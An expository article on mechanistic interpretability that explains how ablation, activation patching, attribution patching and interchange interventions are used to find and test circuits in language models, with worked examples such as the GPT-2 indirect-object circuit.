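# Explaining and Steering Neural Networks by Changing Their Internal Parts, and How the Explanations Are Tested

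## The parts of a language model and what changing one can show

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Much of the work in its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, is experimental. Researchers make a deliberate change inside the network, called an *intervention*, let the rest of the computation run as usual, and observe the output. If the output changes, the altered part had some causal role in producing it, and enough of these experiments may add up to an explanation of the behaviour. Interventions can also steer a model towards behaviour that someone wants, even if nobody understands why the intervention works.

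A language model is a computer program, and its developers have every number in it. A post by the Stanford AI Lab describes it as something of a paradox that anyone with the code can follow the arithmetic step by step and still not learn what people want to know, such as whether the model treats groups fairly or is safe to deploy. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, grant that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. People lack a much shorter description that they can understand and that is still true of the arithmetic. Interventions are a way to check whether a proposed short description is true.

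### From text to scores

Nearly all of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits its input text into *tokens* (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. This is the initial value of the *residual stream*, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which compares the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. The vector at each position may contain hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

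Each layer makes two additions to the stream. One comes from *attention heads*, which work in parallel and move information between tokens. For each position, a head computes how much to draw on every position up to that point, reads the stream there, and writes a transformed mixture of what it read into the stream at the current position. The other addition comes from a *multi-layer perceptron* (MLP), which handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, passes each of these through a simple nonlinear function (for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies the result back down to the width of the stream. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's *neurons*. If h₍ₗ₎ stands for the stream after layer l and h′₍ₗ₎ for the stream between the two additions, then, leaving out a step that rescales the vector:

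h′₍ₗ₎ = h₍ₗ₋₁₎ + Attention₍ₗ₎(h₍ₗ₋₁₎)

h₍ₗ₎ = h′₍ₗ₎ + MLP₍ₗ₎(h′₍ₗ₎)

The final stream is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the heads and MLPs added to it. A last matrix turns this vector into a score, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The computation from tokens to logits is called a *forward pass*. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers have used for many of these experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

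A language model computes with two kinds of numbers. *Weights* are the entries of its matrices, which are learned during training and stay the same for every input. *Activations* are the values the network computes while it processes a particular input.

Because the stream is a sum of contributions, an experimenter can subtract one head's contribution and leave the rest in place. Later layers then take the altered stream as input, so their own contributions change too. This knock-on effect makes the experiment informative but also makes the result hard to interpret.

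### Setting a value by hand

A model's forward pass can be drawn as a graph with a node for every value and an arrow from each value to the ones that depend on it. The graph runs from the tokens to the logits without loops. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats it as the full causal graph of the model's behaviour. Any *component*, meaning any part that one can change separately (a neuron, a head, a layer, a direction in the stream, a weight matrix), is therefore a possible cause of the output. In the formal version that Geiger and colleagues use, every node has a *mechanism*, the function that computes its value from other values. A *hard* intervention replaces that function with a constant, and a *soft* intervention replaces it with a different function. In both cases, everything downstream is recomputed as usual. Geiger and colleagues point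 out that one can measure and manipulate every small variable in a network exactly, which is not possible for weather, brains or economies.

A notation from Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, fits most such experiments. Choose a metric M that turns the model's output into a single number for the behaviour, often the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Choose a set of components S. Run the model on an input x, then run it on x again with reference values in place of S's own activations. The effect of the intervention is

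s(S,x) = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced)

and the average over many inputs gives the effect on the behaviour as a whole. A large positive number means that the behaviour suffers without S. A negative one means that S was working against it, which does happen: Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found heads in GPT-2 small that reliably push against the correct answer.

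The formula doesn't specify the reference values, and the result depends on which ones are used. An *ablation* removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. *Activation patching* replaces a component's value with the one it had on a different input. Wang and colleagues preferred averages to zeros because zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on a component's usual output as a sort of constant. They also found that zeroing gave noisy results.

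Researchers can change a model's weights and architecture as well as its activations. A changed activation lasts for one run, while a changed weight affects every input until someone changes it back. A researcher who alters the architecture, by deleting a layer or replacing an MLP with a more readable module that imitates it, is strictly speaking studying a different network.

### From brain lesions to mediation analysis

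Neurologists used this reasoning in the nineteenth century, when Broca and Wernicke linked brain regions to functions by studying the deficits that follow damage. In a famous later case, patient H.M. lost most of his ability to form new memories after surgeons removed part of his medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus. Researchers inferred that the hippocampus has a crucial role in acquiring memories, as *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* recounts. But a single deficit is weak evidence that a region is specialised, because damage may make a patient worse at everything. Neuropsychologists therefore value double dissociations, which *Methods matter*, a primer on such techniques, describes as cases where a lesion in one area impairs function A but not function B, and a lesion in another area impairs B but not A.

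The computer scientist Allen Newell brought the idea into engineering and called it ablation, according to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025). In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) applied it to a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. They disabled its units one at a time by setting all of a unit's incoming weights to zero. The network had no bias terms, so this was equivalent to holding the unit's activation at zero. Disabling one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, spread over many digits. Disabling another lowered it by 11.6 points, mostly on the digit 1, and four of the twenty units in the first hidden layer had little effect when disabled. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* observes that lesion studies have mostly perturbed one element at a time. Doing only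 that here would have been misleading, because disabling two units together did more harm than the sum of their separate losses, which suggests that units could partly compensate for each other's loss.

A lesion shows that a part matters but not what passes through it. *Causal mediation analysis*, a method from statistics, measures how much of an effect passes through a given part. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then acts on the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is the *mediator*. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated the neurons and attention heads of language models as mediators, with gender bias as their test case.

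In the paper's worked example, the model is given the prompt "The nurse said that" and gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The *total effect* of the new word is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The *indirect effect* through a given neuron is the proportional change when "nurse" stays in the prompt but that neuron is set to the value it takes for "man". The *direct effect* is the proportional change when "man" replaces "nurse" in the prompt but the neuron is held at its "nurse" value.

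Researchers can run a network on the same sentence as often as they like, under any change, whereas a patient in a clinical trial either took the drug or did not. Vig and colleagues found that, on one set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, intervening on just 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads had the same effect as intervening on all of them. In a copy of the model with random weights, the total effect on the profession prompts was 0.12, compared with 112 in the trained model, so the bias came from training and not from the architecture. Mueller and colleagues credit Vig's paper with popularising causal methods in the field.

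### Scoring an explanation

Suppose that M averages 4.0 in normal runs. It falls to 1.0 when an experimenter removes the components S, and it is 3.0 when the experimenter keeps only S and replaces everything else with reference values. *Necessity* is the share of the behaviour that disappears along with S:

1 − 1.0/4.0 = 0.75

*Sufficiency* is the share that survives with S alone:

3.0/4.0 = 0.75

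Figures of this size are common. According to Barez and colleagues, a *circuit* (a subset of components and connections said to produce a behaviour) typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of that behaviour. They also recommend comparing both scores with those of random sets of components of the same size, since removing a big enough part of any network does damage. The ratios only make sense if M is zero when the behaviour is absent. If a removal drives M below zero, necessity exceeds 1.

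The two scores agree here only by coincidence. If either of two parallel circuits is enough to produce a behaviour, each has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0. If a behaviour needs two parts in sequence, each has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.

*Specificity*, an idea that comes from the double dissociation, is how far an intervention affects the target behaviour and leaves others alone. The survey's formula divides the size of the effect on the target by the summed sizes of the effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. If removing S has an effect of 3.0 on the target and 1.0 on each of two controls, specificity is 3/(3 + 1 + 1) = 0.6. The score depends on the choice of controls, because side effects on behaviours outside that set do not lower it.

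*Faithfulness*, the broadest of these terms, means how closely an explanation matches what the network actually computes, as measured by interventions. Wang and colleagues measured it in their study of how GPT-2 small completes one type of sentence. In one example, Mary and John go to a shop, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". On average, the model scores the right name 3.56 logits above the wrong one. Their circuit of 26 attention heads, running alone, came within 0.46 of that figure, which is 87% of the full model's performance. Faithfulness in this sense is the same as sufficiency. Many researchers call a circuit faithful only if it is also necessary, and Barez and colleagues also use the word for whether a method's importance scores agree with the measured effects.

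*Completeness* asks whether the explanation has left anything out. The same study shows why a good faithfulness score does not settle the matter. Some of the 26 heads, the Name Movers, copy the right name to the output. When the researchers knocked out all of them, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the job. (So a low necessity score does not show that a component was idle.) Their test of completeness is to remove the same components K from the circuit and from the whole model and compare the damage. For every choice of K within the circuit,

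|M(circuit without K) − M(model without K)|

should be small. There are far too many choices to try them all. Random choices gave small gaps, and so did removing whole classes of heads, but a deliberate search for bad cases found a gap of 3.09, nearly the size of the entire behaviour. The circuit does well at reproducing the intact model and can fail badly at predicting a damaged one.

### Where, what and how

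Even perfect scores would not show what kind of thing someone has explained. A claim that a behaviour depends on certain heads is about *where* the network computes it. A claim that a direction in the residual stream stands for the subject of the sentence is about *what* a component represents. A third kind of claim describes the *algorithm* the network uses. For the sentence about Mary and John, the proposed algorithm is to find all the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the name that is left.

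Removing a component gives good evidence about where a network does something, but much weaker evidence about what the component represents or which algorithm the network uses. To support a claim about representation, a researcher has to change an internal value and get the particular change in output that its supposed content predicts. To support a claim about an algorithm, the researcher also has to show that *interchange interventions*, which swap internal values between two inputs, alter the network's answer in the way that the same swap alters the algorithm's. Even then, more than one algorithm may fit the results, a problem called *identifiability*.

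Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed how little we can learn about an algorithm from locating the parts it depends on. They simulated the MOS 6502, the chip family behind the Apple I and the Atari game console, and removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn to see whether three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped every game. Some of the rest were needed by only one game, so a researcher might call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple functions, such as addition, that one game happens to need where another does not. The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game needed, but it did not show that any transistor was specifically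 for that game. They add that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip could have repeated a single operation, which is a fair argument for the narrow, artificial-looking tasks that interpretability researchers tend to choose.

Successful steering can lead to a similar mistake. A common technique adds a *steering vector* to a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. If this works, it shows that the vector changes the model's behaviour, but it does not explain why the model behaves as it does without the vector.

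Changing a model's internal parts can steer its output without explaining how the model normally produces it. For example, the logits are a linear readout of the final residual stream, apart from a rescaling step. Adding a large enough multiple of the vector that the readout uses to score "she" will usually make "she" the top prediction after any prompt, but this doesn't explain why the model preferred "she" after "nurse". The same limit applies in less trivial cases. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that moves a model towards or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the direction is the only, or the complete, way the model represents refusal.

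Evidence that a part produces an output in normal runs also doesn't show that removing the part would prevent that output. There is good evidence that the Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output in normal runs. But removing all of them would reduce the logit difference by 5%, and the model would still answer "Mary".

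## Removing and swapping activations to find the parts behind a behaviour

To remove an attention head from a computation, a researcher has to replace its output, because later layers still take a vector as input. *Zero ablation* replaces the output with zeros, which deletes everything the head contributed. *Mean ablation* uses the head's average output over a set of reference prompts, and *resample ablation* uses its output on one other prompt. Mean and resample ablation keep whatever the reference prompts have in common with the original prompt and delete only what differs, so the choice of reference prompts partly determines what the experiment tests.

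For their sentences about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues averaged activations over prompts built from the same templates but with three unrelated names. These averages keep the grammar and the fact that a name should come next, but lose the fact that one name occurs twice, which the model needs to pick the right name. Averages over the original sentences would have kept that repetition too. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever determines that a name comes next, and mean ablation if you take that for granted.

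### Patching one activation at a time

Activation patching is resample ablation with a matched pair of prompts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. The researcher first runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activations. The second run uses a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". The third run uses the corrupted prompt again, but replaces one component's activation with its activation from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that matters for the answer. The researcher repeats the third run for every other component.

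The usual score is the share of the lost behaviour that patching restores:

recovery = (M(patched) − M(corrupted)) / (M(clean) − M(corrupted))

Suppose M is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If M is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 2 after patching, recovery is (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.75. The scores of different components don't have to add up to 1, because one component may feed into another.

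This ratio is misleading when the two prompts give nearly the same score. If M is 0.10 on the clean prompt and 0.08 on the corrupted one, and patching yields 0.14, then recovery is 0.06/0.02 = 3, which suggests a huge effect even though patching changed M by only 0.06. The same formula can score a whole circuit, with the circuit's output in place of the patched run, and the result can fall far outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in a small model with a faithfulness of 3.48.

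Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, ran into this problem when they looked for circuits behind a model's answers to single exam questions. Their M was the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. On one marketing question the model scored −0.04, the corrupted question gave −0.16, and a circuit scored 0.10. The ratio was 2.15, although the circuit favoured the right option and the model did not. They proposed a bounded score instead:

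1 − min(|M(model) − M(circuit)| / |M(model) − M(corrupted)|, 1)

Here the circuit differs from the model by 0.14, more than the 0.12 gap between the two prompts, so it scores 0. The new score always lies between 0 and 1 and penalises overshooting as much as undershooting. It is still uninformative when the gap is very small, because a circuit that is slightly off and one that is far off both score 0.

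### From components to connections

Patching a head's output changes what every later component receives. *Path patching* replaces the output only along a chosen connection, such as from one head to one later head, and every other component still receives the head's original output, so the measured effect comes from that connection.

Wu and Barez count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small and 386,713 in a Llama model with about a billion parameters. *Automated circuit discovery* (ACDC), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a program to search them. The program starts at the output and works backwards. At each connection it patches in the corrupted value, and if M changes by less than a threshold τ, it deletes the connection. Otherwise it keeps the connection and goes on to those that feed it. The connections that remain are the circuit. According to Barez and colleagues, the result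 is sensitive to the threshold and to the order in which the program tests the connections.

*Attribution patching* replaces all these separate runs with calculus. A *backward pass*, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the rate at which M would change with a small change in each internal value. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) multiplies this rate by the size of the change that patching would make. For the connection from component i to component j,

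s₍ᵢⱼ₎ ≈ ∂M/∂h₍ᵢⱼ₎ · (h₍ᵢⱼ₎(clean) − h₍ᵢⱼ₎(corrupted))

where h₍ᵢⱼ₎ is the activation that passes along the connection. If the gradient is 0.5 and the two activations differ by 2, the estimated effect is 1. A common refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input.

The costs for one pair of prompts in GPT-2 small differ enormously:

| Method | Passes through the model |
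|---|---|
| Zero ablation of each head | 1 normal forward pass, then 144 |
| Mean ablation of each head | the same, plus one forward pass per reference prompt to compute the averages |
| Activation patching of each head | 2 forward passes, then 144 |
| Path patching of each connection | 2 forward passes, then 32,491 |
| ACDC | one forward pass per connection tested, so up to 32,491 |
| EAP | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass |

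### Errors in the gradient shortcut

EAP treats the rest of the network as a straight line, and it isn't one. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, worked out how much this matters. Let a be an activation, δ the change that patching makes to it, ∇M the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives of M. Then

true effect = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

and attribution patching keeps only the first term. Take a toy network in which M = a², and a patch that moves a from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, only half the true effect. The second term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which makes up the difference.

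Earlier fixes used the curvature of the patched component's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature that matters comes from the network downstream of the component. This downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). They compute the second-order term directly, which takes one more backward pass.

How well the correction works depends on the task. On the sentences about Mary and John, a one-step correction reduced the error for GPT-2's five most important components from 18.1% to 12.0% of the range of true effects, and splitting it into five smaller steps reduced the error to 3.0%. In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction overshot and raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps brought it down to 18.0%. On factual recall in the larger Gemma-2-9B, even five steps reduced the error only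 from 60.8% to 56.9%, so a researcher would still have to check the important components by exact patching.

These errors can change which components are included in a circuit. One GPT-2 head that helps detect the repeated name ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. Keeping only the top 20 heads by attribution patching would therefore exclude it. The correction moves it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the second term by that of the first to get a warning score, which needs no exact patching. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

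Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, then tried a remedy that needs less computation. In a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and the estimate for each component tended to be wrong in the same direction across prompts. One can therefore patch a small sample exactly, see how far off the estimates are, and shift the rest accordingly. On single prompts, this lowered the error by up to 26% compared with using the same computation to check the largest estimates exactly. For average effects on factual recall, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error by 75 to 79%.

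### The indirect object circuit

In 2022, Wang and colleagues published a circuit for the sentences about Mary and John, and this circuit became the field's standard test case. The task is called *indirect object identification* (IOI) because the right answer is the person who receives the object.

They worked backwards from the output, first patching each head's direct path to the logits using values from the prompts with three unrelated names. Three heads, the Name Movers, stood out because patching them sharply lowered the logit difference. On average they put 59% of their attention on the right name, and they copy what they attend to. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers computed what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

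The next step was to find out why the Name Movers attend to the right name. Path patching into their *queries*, the vectors that determine where a head attends, identified four S-Inhibition heads, which steer attention away from the repeated name ("S" stands for the subject of the sentence). These depend on heads that detect the repetition. Some attend to the earlier occurrence of the name, and others, called induction heads, attend to the token that followed it. The S-Inhibition heads pass on both the name and the position to avoid, and the position has the larger effect.

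The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including eight Backup Name Movers and two heads that make the right answer less likely. Each head belongs to the circuit only at certain token positions, so the circuit contains 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

The circuit's faithfulness score of 87% was measured with every MLP still running, because the researchers intervened only on attention heads. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of these MLPs together left the model unable to do the task. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the two opposing heads, came within 0.1 logits of the full model, while the full circuit came within 0.46. Yet it was easier to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete, so a researcher who looked only at faithfulness would have chosen the worse explanation.

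### Redundancy and self-repair

Removing heads one at a time can miss heads that matter if one can substitute for another. Suppose that heads A and B both write the right answer and that one copy is enough, so that the model's score is max(A, B). In a normal run, both heads are 1 and the score is 1. Setting either head to 0 leaves the score at 1, so each appears to do nothing, although removing both lowers the score to 0. Restoring activations in a corrupted run does find these heads, because both start at 0 and restoring either one brings the score back to 1. If the model needed both heads, so that the score was min(A, B), removing either one from the normal run would lower the score to 0, but restoring only one in the corrupted run would leave it at 0.

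The backup heads in the IOI circuit are a harder case, because their contribution changes when other heads are removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three Name Movers changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. Such compensation for removed parts is called *self-repair*. McGrath and colleagues reported it in 2023 for whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind model, and named it the Hydra effect.

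Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by any score computed for each component in the intact model. They instead measure each head's effect with the Name Movers in place and again with them removed, then rank heads by how much the effect grows. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a true backup above a head that isn't a backup, where 0.5 is guessing. Ordinary one-at-a-time ablation scored 0.60 and the new method 0.94. The new method depends on knowing which heads to remove first, and its score fell to 0.40 when they removed other trios of heads whose removal did similar damage.

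Does the network really switch on a spare part? Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it doesn't. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether short factual statements were true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons gradually, using a dose λ. At λ = 1 the neurons have their normal value, at λ = −1 they have the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and λ = 0 is halfway between. They then measured the contribution E of other units downstream:

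E(λ) = own + γλ

Of the 81 units that the core neurons could reach, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A unit with a negative slope opposes the core neurons all the time, and an ablation only removes that opposition. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. A backup unit that switched on at a threshold would have produced a step instead of a line.

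This account and the dormant-backup account can both be right. A unit with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes nothing at λ = 1, so it looks idle in the intact model, but it contributes 1 when the signal falls to λ = 0. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that the intervention could reach followed the formula, and all seven were counterweights. The main evidence still comes from a single true-or-false task with a one-token answer.

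*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. Removing ten retrieval heads one by one increased the contribution of backup heads and gradually weakened the heads that normally suppress copying, until almost no suppression remained. Part of self-repair may also occur because the model rescales the residual stream before reading it, so removing one contribution can enlarge the others. Earlier work attributed some self-repair to this rescaling, but in the true-or-false experiments it explained at most 4.5% of the response.

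### How the set-up changes the result

A researcher can corrupt a prompt by swapping the key word for a similar one or by adding random noise to the key word's vector. Earlier work had used noise on GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family, and concluded that the model recalls facts mainly in its early-to-middle MLP layers. When Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on this model, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak was hardly noticeable with swapped words. Across the settings they tried, the peak was 2 to 5 times as high with noise.

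They suspect that noise puts the model into states it never enters in normal use. One early head helps GPT-2 small detect the repeated name, but it appeared harmful in the experiments with noise, probably because the noise had disrupted the head itself. They therefore recommend swapping words instead. They also recommend measuring the logit difference rather than the probability of the right answer. With swapped words, they found both of the heads that push against the right name when they used the logit difference, but only one when they used the probability. If corruption has already brought the probability close to zero, restoring a harmful head can't lower it much further.

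Every head that simple patching detected in GPT-2 small belonged to the published circuit, which is some evidence for the circuit. But with logit difference as the metric, simple patching found only one of the three Name Movers. Finding the other two in the original study took path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

Miller and colleagues turned to the score of the circuit as a whole. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. Then they varied the procedure for the IOI circuit:

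- Replacing connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially, to a median well above 100% when they kept the circuit's specific token positions.
- Resampled values gave lower scores than averages.
- Ignoring token positions, so that each head counted everywhere or nowhere, also lowered the score.
- The score rose with the number of prompts in the average, and it was higher for one order of the two names than for the other.

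The result over 100% is the awkward one because it comes from the version of the test closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed. They had specified their circuit as a set of connections at specific positions.

The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentages are calculated. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.25/2.5 = 90%. Taking the percentages first gives 75% and 150%, an average of 112.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by taking the percentages first. On some individual prompts, the circuit scored tens of thousands of per cent. An average close to 100% can therefore hide large errors in both directions.

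Which connections belong to a circuit can depend on the kind of ablation used, so when two procedures find different circuits, one is not necessarily better at finding the true one. Miller and colleagues tested this on tiny transformers compiled from known programs. In one of them, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection is part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with an identical copy. Three discovery algorithms had seemed to make mistakes on these models, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once the correct circuit was defined using the same kind of ablation as the algorithms used.

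The circuit found also depends on the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a search run on an even mixture of IOI sentences and sequences to complete. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.63 on each task, although the circuit found on sequences alone scored below zero on IOI. A researcher who thought the mixture was one task would see a respectable score and no sign that the circuit served two. Not every mixture gave this result. Circuits can also vary when the task stays the same, which *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examines and a later section covers.

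### What a circuit can support

A well-run patching experiment shows how much changing a component affects a chosen metric, for the prompts and replacement values tested. People usually want to conclude more than that, and each further conclusion needs its own evidence.

Zhang and colleagues caution that a circuit may be unfaithful even when the estimates for each of its components are accurate, because the components may interact when a researcher removes many at once. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits of equal size and finds cases where the circuit with the higher faithfulness score on the tested prompts is worse at reproducing the model on unseen ones. The paper attributes this to the score, which measures how closely a circuit matches the intact model while the rest of the network runs on artificial values.

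A circuit's robustness to patching can be guaranteed for a limited range of conditions. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) consider every value that the components outside the circuit could take for any input within a small distance of a given one, rather than a single replacement value. They check whether any of these values would push the circuit's output beyond a set tolerance. If none would, the circuit is provably robust to patching in that neighbourhood. The proof doesn't cover inputs further away, or show that no other circuit would pass. Later sections discuss uniqueness and a separate problem, which is that patching a direction inside a component may work through a normally dormant pathway.

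Researchers can also gain some confidence in a circuit by using it to predict behaviour that played no part in finding it. The IOI circuit picks the right name by avoiding the repeated one, so repeating both names should cause the model to make more mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John hands over the object. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the heads do on them.

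## Swapping internal values to test a proposed algorithm

Wang and colleagues found the parts of the IOI circuit first and worked out the algorithm from them. Researchers can also start by writing down an algorithm that would solve the task, then check whether the network implements it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher decides what the algorithm is before looking for where the network stores the algorithm's variables.

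### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

The theory behind this strategy is *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each variable in the algorithm corresponds to some part of the network, and changing that part always has the same effect as changing the variable in the algorithm. Giving the same answers as the network is not enough, since many different algorithms can do that.

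Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, without mistakes. One hypothesis, adapted from an example by the Stanford AI Lab, is that it computes a + b, stores the sum at a place L, and then adds c. To test this with an interchange intervention, we run the network on a *source* input, (3, 5, 1), and record the activation at L. We then run it on a *base* input, (1, 2, 4), but insert the recorded activation at L. The base input alone gives 7. The source's a + b is 8, so if the hypothesis is right, the output should change to 8 + 4 = 12.

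Activation patching uses the same operation, but here the hypothesis predicts the exact new output, not just that it will change. The output would be 1 + 5 + 4 = 10 if L held only b, 9 if L held the final answer, and still 7 if the network did not use L.

A pair of inputs is useless for testing a hypothesis if, under that hypothesis, the swap should leave the output unchanged. Suppose a rival hypothesis is that the network computes b + c first. For these two inputs b + c is 6 both times, so under that hypothesis the output should be 7, but swapping an unused part of the network would also give 7. For this reason, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) concentrated on pairs for which the swap should change the output. The paper applied the method to models that judge how two sentences are logically related.

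*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If 90 of 100 swaps give the predicted output, IIA is 0.90. The chance score depends on the task and is often around 0.5 for yes-or-no questions. The network's mistakes on the task usually lower IIA too.

L can get a perfect score without holding the sum. It might hold 3 and 5 separately, with the network adding them later, and moving both numbers across would also produce 12. To rule this out, a researcher has to search inside L for a smaller part that holds a alone. If swapping that part changes the output to 3 + 2 + 4 = 9, then L contains the two numbers and not just their sum.

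Researchers can also build an algorithm into a network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) does this by training the weights until swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts.

### Variables spread over many neurons

In a real network nobody knows where L is, and a variable need not have neurons of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that decides whether two inputs p and q are both true (1 for true, 0 for false). It has two neurons:

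h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which is correct in all four cases. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). If h₁ held p, swapping in the source's h₁ should change the answer to "true". But the source's h₁ is 0.60 and the base's h₂ is 0.94, so the sum is only 1.54 and the answer stays "false". The swap fails because the network keeps p and q in separate directions that are rotated by 20 degrees from the neurons' axes, so each neuron contains a mix of both. If we rotate the activations back, swap the first coordinate and then restore the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true".

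*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns such a rotation. Let R be the rotation and m a list with a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for each coordinate to keep. The intervention is

h(new) = R⁻¹[(1 − m) ∘ R h(base) + m ∘ R h(source)]

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. A program makes many such swaps and uses gradient descent to adjust R until the network's outputs match the algorithm's as closely as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

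Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects are equal within both pairs or unequal within both. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. The natural algorithm checks each pair for equality and compares the results. DAS found subspaces for both checks in the first layer, with an IIA of 1.00 on its training pairs. A search through groups of neurons reached only 0.60, and the neurons closest to the DAS solution scored 0.73. Geiger and colleagues then looked for the identity of the first object inside the subspace for the first check. This test scored about 0.5, which is chance, so the network seems to have stored whether the first two objects were equal rather than the objects themselves.

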